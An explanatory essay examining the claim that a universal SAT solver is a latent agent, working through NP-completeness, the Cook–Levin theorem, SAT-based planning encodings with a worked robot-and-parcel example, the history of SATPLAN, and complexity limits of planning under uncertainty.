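# NP-completeness and the claim that a universal problem solver is a latent agent

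## What is being claimed, and what are SAT, NP-completeness and a solver?

A SAT solver is a computer program that takes a logical formula and searches for values of the variables that make it true. Many other problems can be turned into such formulas, including planning problems, where the task is to find actions from a given list that lead from a starting situation to a goal. Some people therefore argue that a good enough general solver is a latent agent, meaning that it would become an agent if someone put it to use in the right way. If someone writes a goal into a formula, uses the solver to find a plan and carries the plan out, the whole system behaves much like something with a purpose. In a thread on the forum LessWrong, *What would you do with a solution to 3-SAT?*, one commenter judged such a system "sufficient to act like an intelligence", provided that the solver was fast.

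The reply starts from an ordinary computer. Its processor can run any program, including any agent that someone manages to write as a program, but nobody concludes from this that the processor has goals. A device is universal for a class of problems if it can handle every problem in the class once someone has written the problem down in a suitable form. On this view, universality is not evidence of goals, because any goals come from the input.

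### Satisfiability, by hand

SAT, short for satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the whole formula true. The formula usually comes as a set of clauses. A clause is a list of variables or negated variables of which at least one must hold, and a satisfying assignment has to make every clause hold at once. Take three variables, x, y and z, and four clauses:

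- x or y
- not x, or z
- not x, or not z
- not y, or z

If x is true, the second clause requires z to be true and the third requires z to be false, which is impossible, so x must be false. The first clause then requires y to be true, and the fourth then requires z to be true. Of the eight possible assignments, only "x false, y true, z true" satisfies all four clauses. If a fifth clause, "not y, or not z", is added, no assignment satisfies all five.

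Three variables allow eight assignments, and each further variable doubles the number, so n variables allow 2ⁿ. With a thousand variables, there are too many to check one by one. The computer scientist Aaronson writes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before a computer finishes a search of that size.

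### Easy to check, apparently hard to find

But a computer can quickly check a proposed assignment by reading through the clauses once and confirming that each contains something true. Answers to Sudoku, jigsaw puzzles and the factoring of large numbers are also quick to check. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. For SAT, the proof is the satisfying assignment. The definition doesn't require such proofs for "no" answers, and nobody knows a general way to give short proofs that a formula has no satisfying assignment.

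In this field, an algorithm runs "quickly", or efficiently, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. Computer scientists call this polynomial time. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, counts as inefficient. Aaronson grants that this distinction can mislead, since an algorithm taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would in practice beat one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. But it has matched practical experience so often that theorists are comfortable with it.

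The problems that an efficient algorithm can solve outright form the class P, which lies inside NP. Whether the two classes are in fact the same is the P versus NP question. Nobody has proved an answer, but Aaronson reports that essentially all complexity theorists work on the assumption that P and NP differ, which would mean that some answers are easy to check and still hard to find. (The letters NP stand for "nondeterministic polynomial time", not, as people often suppose, for "non-polynomial".)

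### Reductions and three papers

A reduction is a fast translation of every instance of one problem into an instance of another that has the same answer. Consider, for example, the problem of deciding whether a map can be coloured with red, green and blue so that no two neighbouring countries match. To reduce it to SAT, we give each country three variables: "this country is red", "this country is green" and "this country is blue". One clause per country requires at least one of its variables to be true. Three clauses per border prevent the two neighbours from both being red, both green or both blue. A map with 50 countries and 120 borders yields 150 variables and 410 clauses, and the formula has a satisfying assignment exactly when the map has a colouring.

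The direction of a reduction matters. Translating colouring into SAT lets anyone with a SAT solver colour maps, while translating SAT into colouring shows that colouring is at least as hard as SAT. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every problem in NP reduces to it.

Cook (1971), in *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures*, published the first results of this kind. He stated them in terms of tautologies, which are formulas that are true under every assignment. A formula is satisfiable exactly when its negation is not a tautology. His notion of reduction was looser than the translation above. One problem reduced to another if a computer could solve the first in polynomial time with an "oracle" that instantly answered questions about the second. Johnson (2012), in *A Brief History of NP-Completeness, 1954–2012*, points out that Cook's proofs nevertheless needed only the plain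 translation. Cook also showed that clauses of at most three entries suffice. That restricted problem is 3-SAT, the one in the title of the forum thread.

Leonid Levin, working in Moscow, independently reached much the same results, which he submitted in June 1972 and published in 1973. *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (Levin, 1973) deals with problems in which one is given x and must find a y of comparable length such that the pair passes a quick test. ("Sequential search" is a mistranslation; Johnson explains that the Russian word, *perebor*, means something closer to exhaustive search.) Levin called a problem "universal" if every search problem reduces to it, and he listed six, including one about Boolean formulas and one about filling a grid with numbers under rules about which numbers may be adjacent. Unlike Cook's, his definition of a reduction requires a second algorithm that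 translates the solution back, in addition to the one that translates the question. Getting a plan from a SAT solver depends on this second algorithm, because the solver outputs true and false values and the user needs a list of actions.

Karp's *Reducibility among Combinatorial Problems* (1972) added 19 problems, by Johnson's count, to those known to be NP-complete. They include the knapsack problem and the search for a route that visits every point of a network once. Karp concluded that either all of these problems have polynomial-time algorithms or none of them does. In an introduction to a reprint of the paper, Karp (2010) wrote that he saw at once from Cook's paper that many familiar problems were likely to have "the same universal role as satisfiability". Neither Cook nor Karp coined the name "NP-complete", which won as a write-in candidate in a poll on terminology that Donald Knuth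 held among specialists. The result was announced in January 1974.

### The Cook-Levin theorem

The Cook–Levin theorem states that SAT is NP-complete, which means that SAT is in NP and that every problem in NP reduces to it. The first part is easy to prove. For the second, Cook used one general translation instead of a separate one for each of the infinitely many problems in NP. This works because every problem in NP has a machine that checks proposed answers within a limited number of steps, and a formula can describe every step of that machine's run.

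His machine is a Turing machine, a bare mathematical model of a computer with a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite list of internal states. Suppose that it runs for at most T steps. It can then never get past square T, so a finite number of yes-or-no facts describes the whole run, and each fact gets a variable:

- square s holds symbol a at step t;
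- the machine is in state q at step t;
- the head is on square s at step t.

The clauses then set the conditions for a proper run. At every step the head is on exactly one square, each square holds exactly one symbol, and the machine is in exactly one state. At the first step the tape holds the input. From each step to the next, everything changes according to the machine's rules. For every square s and step t, a rule such as "in state q, reading a, go to state r" becomes a clause with four entries: the machine is not in state q at step t, or the head is not on s at step t, or s does not hold a at step t, or the machine is in state r at step t+1. Finally, the machine must reach an accepting state.

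An assignment that satisfies all these conditions is a complete record of a run that ends in "yes". Cook's machine is nondeterministic, meaning that its rules permit more than one move at some steps, so the solver has to find moves that lead to "yes". Choosing those moves amounts to guessing the proof that the machine then checks. A satisfying assignment therefore exists exactly when a valid proof does.

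Stating that the head is never in two places at once takes one clause for each pair of squares at each step, or 495,000 clauses for a run of 100 steps. The total number of clauses grows roughly with the cube of the running time, so writing the formula takes only polynomial time. Planning problems can be encoded the same way. If the state of a warehouse replaces the tape, and the effects of actions replace the machine's rules, the formula describes a plan.

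### How a solver works, and what an oracle would be

Most modern solvers, including the widely used CaDiCaL and Glucose, use a method called conflict-driven clause learning. *G-RRM* (2026) and *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) outline the same cycle. The solver picks a variable, usually one with a high activity score, and guesses a value for it. It then works out what follows from the guess. If all but one of the entries in a clause are false, the last one must be true. In the four-clause example, guessing that x is true forces z to be true, and the third clause fails. The solver traces the failure back through the forced values to the guesses responsible and adds a new clause that rules out that combination, in this case "not x". As *Dsat* (2026), a paper on a solver for discrete logic, notes, the original formula already implies each learned clause, so adding one never removes a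 solution. The solver then backs up, often past several guesses that had nothing to do with the failure, and continues the search. Every so often it drops all its guesses and starts again, keeping the more useful learned clauses. If it reaches a contradiction with no guess left to undo, it reports that the formula has no satisfying assignment.

The procedure is the same whether x stands for a lorry being in Leeds or a wire carrying a current. Geffner (2018), in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, calls solvers general in this sense because a solver has to handle any problem that fits its kind of model, without first training on similar ones. Geffner adds that complete algorithms for such models take time that is exponential in the number of variables, or worse, so people who build solvers try to put off that growth as long as possible by exploiting the structure of each problem.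 Hecher, Fichte and colleagues (2023), in *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, describe gains of orders of magnitude since a breakthrough around the millennium, even though SAT remains a textbook case of worst-case hardness.

A real solver does one of three things with a formula: it returns a satisfying assignment, reports that none exists, or runs out of time. An NP oracle is an imagined device that immediately answers any NP question with yes or no. These answers are enough to find a full satisfying assignment. The user first asks whether the formula is satisfiable and, if it is, whether it is still satisfiable with x fixed as true. If not, the user fixes x as false, and then moves on to y in either case. A formula with a thousand variables takes about a thousand questions. Nobody has built such a device. Levin proved that every search problem has an algorithm whose running time is the best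 possible, up to a constant factor and a modest additional term, but the best possible time may still be exponential. Much of the discussion of universal solvers as agents, including the forum thread, is about the oracle, while the programs that people run are solvers.

### Tools and agents

The argument about solvers is related to an older one about the difference between tools and agents. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticised the institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting that difference. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which considers many routes, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The user may follow or ignore it.

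Karnofsky wrote out the difference between a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given the existing data. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including what the action would probably bring about and which other actions score well, while the agent executes the action. The tool has no instruction to maximise anything, so he called it "a category error" to describe such a program as "wanting" something. He added that programmers can choose either second step wherever they can separate it from the calculation, and that most existing software allows this.

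A SAT solver only determines whether an acceptable action exists, but it can be used for Karnofsky's first step, finding the best action. The user asks it whether any plan scores at least 500 and, if so, whether any scores at least 750, and continues narrowing the range. With a thousand possible scores, ten such questions find the highest achievable one. Turning the solver into Karnofsky's agent then requires only writing the formulas and adding the "execute" line.

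### The claim as an argument

"Agent" needs a meaning that does not build in a parameter to maximise. Here it means a system that chooses actions in the world for their effects and would choose differently if those effects were different. A bounded planning problem asks whether some plan of at most a stated number of steps leads from a given start to a goal; that number of steps is the horizon. With these terms the claim runs as follows:

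1. Bounded planning reduces to SAT.
2. A universal solver can therefore plan for any goal.
3. Planning for goals is what makes an agent.
4. So the solver is an agent in waiting.

Premise 1 is a technical claim to be settled by proof. Geffner gives the standard result, which goes back to Henry Kautz and Bart Selman in 1996, that classical planning is NP-complete when the horizon is fixed. In classical planning, the start and the effects of every action are fully known. Premise 2 is also technical, but it depends on the words "any" and "can". How much "any" covers depends on which goals someone can state as a formula, and what "can" means depends on whether the device is a solver or an oracle.

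Premise 3 is philosophical. No theorem about formulas settles what an agent is, and two people who agree on every fact about a solver's code may still disagree about what an agent is. The conclusion in line 4 depends on both sorts of premise, and its phrase "in waiting" has more than one meaning. It may mean that the solver already contains an agent, which we would test by looking inside the program. It may mean that a small addition would turn the solver into an agent, in which case we would need to examine the addition. Or it may mean that solvers tend to become agents, which would require some process that pushes them to become agents.

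## How is a planning problem turned into a SAT formula?

The first premise of the argument, that bounded planning reduces to SAT, rests on a method that Henry Kautz and Bart Selman proposed in 1992. The user chooses a horizon and writes a formula that is satisfiable exactly when some plan within that horizon reaches the goal. In *Encoding Plans in Propositional Logic*, Kautz, McAllester and Selman (1996) call such a reduction "constructive" if, like Levin's, it comes with a fast way to translate solutions back, in this case from satisfying assignments into plans.

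The method needs a list of facts, each true or false at any given time, and a list of actions. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before the action can occur, and effects, which hold afterwards.

### A robot, a parcel and two rooms

A robot and a parcel are in room A, and the parcel must end up in room B. Four facts describe any situation: the robot is in B, the parcel is in A, the parcel is in B, and the robot holds the parcel. "The robot is in A" needs no separate variable, because the robot is in A whenever it is not in B. There are six actions.

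| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Move to B | robot not in B | robot in B |
| Move to A | robot in B | robot not in B |
| Pick up in A | robot not in B; parcel in A | parcel held; parcel not in A |
| Pick up in B | robot in B; parcel in B | parcel held; parcel not in B |
| Drop in A | robot not in B; parcel held | parcel in A; parcel not held |
| Drop in B | robot in B; parcel held | parcel in B; parcel not held |

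A horizon of 3 allows three steps. Step 1 leads from time 0, the start, to time 1, and step 3 ends at time 3. Each of the four facts gets a variable for each of the four times, such as "parcel in B at time 2", which makes 16 variables. Each of the six actions gets a variable for each of the three steps, such as "drop in B at step 3", which adds 18 more, so the formula has 34 variables in total.

Clauses then encode the preconditions and effects of each action. To drop the parcel in B at step 3, the robot must hold it at time 2, which gives the clause "no drop in B at step 3, or parcel held at time 2". The effect of the same drop gives the clause "no drop in B at step 3, or parcel in B at time 3". The table lists ten preconditions and ten effects, so each step needs twenty such clauses.

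These twenty clauses give the consequences of each action but place no limits on what happens when nobody acts. An assignment in which the robot does nothing and the parcel appears in B at time 1 would satisfy all of them. The formula therefore also needs clauses, called frame axioms, that allow a fact to change only if some action changed it. For example, if the parcel is in B at time 3 and was not there at time 2, the robot must have dropped it there at step 3. Written as a clause, this is "parcel in B at time 2, or parcel not in B at time 3, or drop in B at step 3". Each of the four facts can change from false to true or back, so each step needs eight frame axioms.

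Finally, the robot may take at most one action per step. Six actions form 15 pairs, and each pair gets a clause that rules out doing both at once. The robot can still do nothing in a step, so the formula also covers plans shorter than the horizon.

So each step takes 10 + 10 + 8 + 15 = 43 clauses, and three steps take 129. Four clauses with a single entry each describe the start: the robot is not in B, the parcel is in A, the parcel is not in B, and the robot does not hold it. One more clause, "parcel in B at time 3", states the goal, which brings the total to 134.

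One can prove such a formula correct by induction over time, as Kautz and colleagues do for their encodings. The variables for time 0 match the given start. If the variables for one time describe a situation that the robot can reach, the clauses for the next step force the variables for the following time to describe one too. To extract the plan, the user lists the true action variables in step order.

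An encoder can still contain mistakes, and the solver cannot detect them. In *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, Abdulaziz and Kurz (2023) wrote an encoder and proved it correct with a theorem prover. They then used it to check a leading SAT planner and found that the planner sometimes wrongly reported that a problem had no plan of a certain length.

### From horizon 0 to horizon 4

The user doesn't need to know the length of the plan in advance. In the standard procedure (Rintanen 2021, *Planning and SAT*), a program tests the formula for horizon 0, then horizon 1, and so on until it finds a satisfying assignment. For the parcel, the formulas for horizons 0 to 3 have 5, 48, 91 and 134 clauses, and only the last has a satisfying assignment.

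The parcel is not in B at the start, so the robot has to drop it there at some step. To do that, the robot must be in B and holding the parcel. It starts in A holding nothing, so both a move and a pick-up have to come before the drop. These two actions can't happen in the same step, so the drop comes at step 3 at the earliest.

With a horizon of 3, the drop takes up step 3 and leaves steps 1 and 2 for the pick-up and the move. If the robot moved first, it would be in B at time 1 while the parcel was still in A, and it could not pick the parcel up at step 2. So it has to pick up first. There is exactly one plan, and this is the assignment that contains it:

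| Time | Robot in B | Parcel in A | Parcel in B | Parcel held | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | true | false | false | pick up in A |
| 1 | false | false | false | true | move to B |
| 2 | true | false | false | true | drop in B |
| 3 | true | false | true | false | none |

A solver that learns clauses from its failures can find this assignment after two wrong guesses. Suppose it first guesses that the parcel is in B at time 2. The start already rules out a drop in B at step 1, so the guess forces a drop in B at step 2. The robot must then be in B and hold the parcel at time 1, which requires a move and a pick-up in the same step. This is a contradiction, so the solver learns that there is no drop in B at step 2. The drop must therefore come at step 3. Suppose the solver next guesses that the robot does not hold the parcel at time 1. Then the pick-up and the move must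 both happen at step 2, which is another contradiction. The robot must therefore hold the parcel at time 1, and every remaining value follows without further guessing.

With a horizon of 4, the formula has 44 variables, 177 clauses and five satisfying assignments. Four of the assignments contain the same three actions, with an idle step before, between or after them. In the fifth, the robot picks up the parcel, moves, drops it and goes back to A. *Counting and Reasoning with Plans* (2025) explains that satisfying assignments and bounded plans match one to one under an encoding like this, so a program that counts assignments also counts plans.

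The formula doesn't rank the five plans, so the one the solver returns depends on details such as the order in which it tries the variables and which values it tries first. Someone who wants the robot to stay in B has to add the clause "robot in B at time 4", which only the four plans with an idle step satisfy. Someone who wants to save the battery also has to add that requirement to the formula.

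Testing the horizons in order always finds the shortest plan, but it can waste a lot of time. Rintanen reports running times for several benchmark problems where the formulas for horizons just below the shortest plan's length, which have no solution, take much longer than the first formula that has one. If the shortest plan has 12 steps, for example, a solver has to rule out every possible 11-step plan but only has to find one 12-step plan that works. If the plan doesn't have to be the shortest, a program can work on several horizons at once and stop when one of them gives a plan. Rintanen's versions of this method can be arbitrarily faster than testing in order, and are never slower by more than a constant factor.

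### One clause for the goal

Only one of the 134 clauses states the goal. The 129 clauses for the three steps describe how robots, parcels and rooms work, and they would be the same if the robot had to bring the parcel back from B to A. Variables are numbers in the solver's input file, so the goal is a line with a single number on it, much like the four lines for the start. Kautz and Selman (1996) wrote in *Pushing the Envelope* that the solvers in their experiments had "no explicit indication as to what stood for a goal". They saw this as an advantage. Most planning programs of the time worked strictly forward from the start or strictly backward from the goal, whereas a solver could draw conclusions from any part of the formula.

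The same 134 clauses can also be used to explain a past event. If someone leaves the robot and the parcel in A and finds the parcel in B three steps later, a satisfying assignment explains what happened in between. Engineers who check computer chip designs adopted the same method soon after it succeeded in planning. They replace the goal with a faulty state, so a satisfying assignment shows how the design can fail. Whether the last clause represents a goal, an observation or a possible fault depends on the people who write the formula and use the answer.

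### How fast the formula grows

For a horizon of n steps, the parcel formula has 10n + 4 variables and 43n + 5 clauses. At 50 steps, that is 504 variables and 2,155 clauses, which fit in a small file. The robot can take one of six actions or do nothing at each step, so there are 7⁵⁰ candidate sequences, or about 1.8 × 10⁴². The formula describes the search problem without listing these candidates, but a short formula can still take a very long time to solve. Some planning problems need plans so long that the formula itself becomes too large to handle.

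Adding objects makes the formula grow faster than adding steps does. With 100 parcels and a robot that can carry any number of them, there are 301 facts and 402 actions, and those actions form 80,601 pairs. If the user enforces the rule of one action per step with one clause per pair, those clauses make up 97% of the 82,807 that each step needs. A modern solver can time out on formulas written this way. The experiments in *Dsat* included the blocks world, a standard test in which a planner has to rearrange stacks of blocks. When the formula stated pair by pair that only one option could hold at a time, CaDiCaL timed out on most of the smallest problems, which had seven or eight blocks. The reported CaDiCaL results use a more compact encoding with counters.

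Much of the work on SAT planning has therefore gone into writing the same problem in fewer symbols, including the frame axioms. For every action and every fact the action does not change, the 1992 encoding had clauses stating that the fact stays the same. It also needed a dummy action for idle steps. This approach would take 36 clauses per step in the parcel problem, while the frame axioms above take eight.

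Splitting up actions also reduces the number of variables. "Move block x from y to z" has 8,000 versions if x, y and z can each be any of 20 blocks. Kautz and colleagues used separate variables for the block, its source and its destination, which cuts the number of variables per step from 8,000 to 60. With this change, solvers could handle blocks-world problems with 20 blocks and 20 moves, without any hints about how to stack blocks.

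A further change lets several actions share a step if they do not interfere with one another. When ten lorries can drive at the same time, the formula needs one step instead of ten. In *Deconstructing Planning as Satisfiability*, Kautz (2006) considers this the key technical advance of 1996.

### How the method fared

According to Kautz, he and Selman proposed the encoding in 1992 to generate interesting test formulas for SAT solvers, and it did not look like a practical way to plan. It looked practical by 1996, when they compared it with Graphplan, a leading specialised planner that Avrim Blum and Merrick Furst had published the year before. Their best results came from Walksat, a solver that starts from a random assignment and repeatedly changes single values to repair failing clauses. Walksat took 22 seconds on one blocks-world problem that took Graphplan more than seven hours. On a larger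 problem, with 19 blocks, Walksat found the shortest plan, 36 actions long, in about 16 minutes. Kautz and Selman knew of no other planner that could solve a problem of that size without special advice about the blocks world.

Kautz and Selman wrote the most compact encodings by hand, using their own understanding of each problem, so the comparison measured their skill as well as the solver's speed. They also reported an artificial set of problems on which Graphplan scaled better than their solvers did. Walksat can't prove that a formula has no solution. For the 19-block problem, a second, systematic solver proved that no plan with 34 actions existed, but it could not find the plan with 36.

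Two years later, at the 1998 International Planning Competition, a SAT planner called Blackbox performed about as well as the best entrants. It encoded problems automatically from the standard planning notation. In *Unifying SAT-based and Graph-based Planning*, Kautz and Selman describe how Blackbox combined Graphplan's data structure with SAT solving, and report that the combination beat both of its predecessors on some hard problems.

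But Blackbox's performance at the 2000 competition was, in Kautz's word, "abysmal". Several of the planners that overtook it used heuristic search, which starts from the initial situation, tries out actions and continues from the situations that seem closest to the goal by a quick estimate. Nobody entered a version of Kautz and Selman's planner in 2002, and many researchers dismissed its earlier success as a fluke.

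In 2004 a new version, Satplan04, won the competition's track for optimal planning without numerical quantities, in which planners had to find the best possible plan. It was the fastest and most robust planner in five kinds of problem and came second in two more. No other planner did better than second place in two kinds of problem. Satplan04's encodings were not new, and the team had lacked time to include a preprocessing step that had been crucial to Blackbox. Kautz attributes the victory to improved SAT solvers and to the organisers' choice of harder problems than in earlier years, when heuristic search could solve most of the problems easily.

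He illustrates the second reason by running six solvers on the same planning formulas and processor. The largest formula, from a problem about airport traffic, had 249,738 variables and almost 14 million clauses. Two solvers from 1997 crashed or found nothing in 24 hours. One from 2001 took 14 minutes, one from 2003 took 28 seconds, and one from 2004 took 13 seconds. The systematic solver that Kautz and Selman used in 1996 had reached its limit at about 2,800 variables and six hours, though on much older computers. This is good evidence for part of the claim about universal solvers, because people who improved a general program, mostly for other uses, also produced a better planner.

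Heuristic search nevertheless remained more popular. Rintanen (2011), in *Planning with Specialized SAT Solvers*, argued that the comparison had been unfair because search planners had rules designed for planning, while SAT solvers guessed without regard to the goal. When he gave the solver even simple rules that directed its search towards the goal, the differences in efficiency disappeared. *Planning as Satisfiability*, an online overview of his work, explains that these rules make the solver start from the goal and look for actions that could bring it about. Solvers with such rules found plans for many standard test problems without undoing a guess. The Madagascar planners, which are based on this work, came second and third in the 2014 competition's "agile" track, which rewards speed.

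To apply such rules, the solver must be told which variables stand for actions and which clause states the goal. Kautz and Selman's solvers had worked without this information. According to the overview, the standard rules of general solvers still work best on problems that are hard because of the number of combinations.

Most planners now use heuristic search, according to *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025). Researchers continue to extend the SAT method. For example, *Towards Numerical TOHTN Planning with SMT-based HTN-SAT Encoding* (2026) extends it to plans that break large tasks into smaller ones and track numerical quantities. How the two methods compare depends on whether the user needs the shortest plan or will accept any plan.

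Filipe and Behnke (2026), in *When both Grounding and not Grounding are Bad*, tested both tasks on 882 problems from nine domains. They chose problems with so many objects that just listing every possible action can cause a planner trouble. Each planner had 30 minutes per problem. When the planners had to find the shortest plan, the paper's best SAT encoding solved 463 problems, an earlier SAT planner called LiSAT solved 427, and the best heuristic-search planner solved 220. When any plan would do, the search planner Powerlifted solved the most problems, 742, while LiSAT solved 606 and the new encoding solved 593.

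Filipe and Behnke point out that a single domain, with 312 of the 882 problems, accounts for most of this deficit. Without it, the new encoding solves 516 of the remaining 570 problems and Powerlifted solves 456. But this comparison favors the SAT planners because it leaves out the domain where they do worst. When all domains are included and weighted equally, Powerlifted is still slightly ahead, solving an average of 79% of the problems in a domain against 75% for the new encoding.

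## Which planning problems does the reduction cover, and can real solvers solve them?

The parcel problem met three conditions that many planning problems don't meet. Its plan was short, every action had one known effect, and the user knew the whole starting situation. The argument's first premise, that bounded planning reduces to SAT, depends on all three.

### How long may the plan be?

The formula contains a separate copy of the clauses for every step, so it stays a manageable size only if the plan does. "Bounded" must therefore mean that the plan's length grows at most polynomially with the length of the problem's description. Stating a limit is not enough, because a limit of 1,000,000 steps takes only seven digits to write but requires a million copies of the clauses.

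The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Before the largest disc can move, all the others must be on the spare peg, and afterwards they all have to move again to get back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n discs need 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and twenty discs need 1,048,575. A description of the twenty-disc puzzle fits on a page, but even at 43 clauses per step, as in the parcel problem, the formula would have about 45 million clauses. With thirty discs, it would have about a thousand times as many.

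The puzzle is easy in another sense, since a program of a few lines can print all the moves. A long plan doesn't by itself make a problem hard. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) points out that a planning problem whose shortest plans are exponentially long could still be in NP, because there might be some other short proof that a plan exists.

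For planning in general, though, nobody expects to find such proofs. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) studies problems of the same form as the parcel problem and proves that deciding whether a plan of any length exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, however long the computation takes. It contains NP, and theorists usually assume that it is larger, though nobody has proved this.

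A computer with little memory can find out whether a very long plan exists, though the search would take far too long to be practical. Suppose there are 100 facts, and so 2¹⁰⁰ possible situations. A shortest plan never visits a situation twice, so it has fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Bylander's algorithm looks for a halfway situation, one that the robot can reach from the start in half the steps and from which it can reach the goal in the other half. It tries every situation in turn and checks each half by the same method. After 100 halvings only single steps are left, so the algorithm stores at most about 100 situations of 100 bits each, or 10,000 bits in total.

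In the other direction, Bylander turned any computation with limited memory into a planning problem by creating an action for each rule of a Turing machine at each square of its tape. Cook's formula needs new variables for every step of the machine's run, but Bylander's list of actions is the same length whether the machine runs for 100 steps or 2¹⁰⁰.

Bylander also considered the question "is there a plan of at most k steps?", where k is part of the input. This is PSPACE-complete too, because the user can set k so high that the limit makes no difference. So if the "stated number of steps" can be any number, the first premise is wrong, on the usual assumption about PSPACE. If the limit is polynomial, the plan is a short proof that anyone can check step by step. The problem is then NP-complete, as Rintanen notes, and the premise holds.

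Planning stays PSPACE-complete even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. It becomes NP-complete if actions can make facts true but never false, because every useful action then makes at least one new fact true, so a plan never needs more actions than there are facts. Nobody knows whether planning is NP-complete when each action has one precondition and one effect.

In practice, the limit on plan length excludes few problems in which the starting state and the effects of actions are known. Rintanen writes that most classes of planning problems have plans of polynomial length. Geffner and Geffner (2018) write in *Compact Policies for Fully-Observable Non-Deterministic Planning as SAT* that exponentially long solutions, such as those for the Tower of Hanoi, are uncommon in classical planning but common when actions have uncertain outcomes.

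### Unknown facts and chance

Suppose the parcel is in one of two lockers and the robot doesn't know which. If the encoder leaves out the clause that says where the parcel is, the solver can set the parcel's location along with the plan. It might return a plan for opening the left locker and an assignment that puts the parcel there. A SAT formula is satisfiable if at least one assignment makes it true, so the plan only has to work for one location, but the robot needs a plan that works for both.

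For two lockers, the encoder can write the formula twice, once for each location, and use the same action variables in both copies. With 20 unknown yes-or-no facts, this would take more than a million copies. Rintanen describes a more compact option, a quantified Boolean formula, which can state that some plan reaches the goal for every combination of the unknown facts. An ordinary SAT solver cannot solve this formula directly because it does not support the "for every" quantifier.

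Chance makes planning harder still, because even a good plan may fail. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) gives the example of building a sand castle. Each attempt to dig a moat succeeds half the time. An attempt to build the castle succeeds half the time if there is a moat and a quarter of the time if there isn't. The plan "dig, dig, build" produces a moat with probability 3/4, so it succeeds with probability 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4, or 0.4375. A plan that digs up to three times, stopping once there is a moat, and then builds succeeds with probability 0.46875. It also takes fewer digs on average, 1.75 instead of 2.

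The sum for the castle has two terms, but if 50 facts can each turn out either way, the sum may have 2⁵⁰ terms, so even checking a given plan is hard. Littman and colleagues show that checking whether a fixed list of actions succeeds with more than a given probability is PP-complete. PP is the class of problems that can be solved by deciding whether more than half of the possible outcomes of a short random computation are "yes".

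Finding a short plan that succeeds with more than a given probability is NP^PP-complete. NP^PP is like NP, except that the computer may use an oracle for PP when it checks a proof. Littman and colleagues give a version of this problem that resembles SAT. Some variables stand for choices and the rest for coin tosses, and the question is whether some setting of the choices satisfies the formula for more than half of all possible tosses. In SAT, the question is only whether any satisfying assignment exists.

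These results apply when a list of facts describes each situation. If the user instead lists every situation separately, finding a short plan is only NP-complete, but with 50 facts the user would have to list about 10¹⁵ situations.

A robot may also have to act without seeing everything. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, studied problems in which actions have random outcomes with known probabilities and the aim is to get the best average result. If the user lists the possible situations and the robot always sees which one it is in, an efficient algorithm finds the best policy, a rule for which action to take when. If the robot sees only part of its situation, the problem is PSPACE-complete, even when the number of steps is limited.

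A robot with partial information may have to base each action on everything it has observed so far. If each observation has two possible results, the plan needs a continuation for each result, so k observations can create up to 2ᵏ branches. Twenty observations can create 1,048,576. The robot follows only one branch when it carries out the plan, but the plan has to contain them all, so it is no longer a short proof. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* considers the same problem when the policy has to be small. That version is NP^PP-complete, so it probably still can't be reduced efficiently to SAT.

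Without any limit on the plan, the classes are larger still. Rintanen gives these results for problems in which a list of facts describes the situation and actions have uncertain outcomes:

| What the robot observes | The problem is complete for | What that class allows |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | EXP | time up to 2 to the power of a polynomial |
| Nothing | EXPSPACE | memory up to 2 to the power of a polynomial |
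| Part of the situation | 2-EXP | time up to 2 to the power of an EXP-sized number |

EXPSPACE and 2-EXP are provably larger than NP, so no polynomial translation into SAT exists for the problems in the last two rows.

### What SAT can still do when outcomes are uncertain

When many branches of a plan call for the same actions, a policy that reuses them can be small. Geffner and Geffner use a SAT solver to look for such policies when the robot sees everything but its actions have several possible outcomes. Their formula describes a controller without using time steps. The controller is a network of numbered nodes, each with an action and a next node for every outcome. The solver first looks for a controller with two nodes, then three, and so on. The controller must keep the goal within reach whatever happens, so the robot reaches it with probability 1 if repeating an action often enough produces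 each of its possible outcomes.

One example is a car on a road where every stretch may cause a flat tyre and every stop has a spare. On a road of 20 stretches, the spares that the driver leaves behind can form 2¹⁹ (524,288) patterns. The driver never needs to know which pattern has formed, so a controller with 40 nodes is enough.

Geffner and Geffner compared their SAT method with three other planners, which each had an hour per problem. In 51 problems about a miner, the nearest places to dig were unsafe, so the shortest plans were misleading. The SAT method solved all 51. PRP, the strongest of the other planners overall, solved about a quarter of the smaller ones and 6% of the larger ones. PRP first plans as if it could choose the outcome of each action and then fills in the cases it has missed, which takes a long time when many plans look good until something goes wrong. Geffner and Geffner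 had added the miner problems as a new test, and PRP did better on the older ones. It solved all 20 of the largest problems in a test about flat tyres, while the SAT method solved none of them.

The method had trouble with problems that needed more than about 30 nodes. It also treats each outcome as either possible or impossible, so it can't search for a plan that works 95% of the time. SAT therefore covers part of planning under uncertainty, mostly where a small policy exists and the user doesn't have to weigh one risk against another.

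### Writing a formula and solving it

Even when a planning problem can be written as a compact formula, a solver may not be able to solve that formula. The reduction turns the problem into a formula and the formula's solution back into a plan, but the solver still has to find the solution, and if the planning problem is hard, the formula is hard too.

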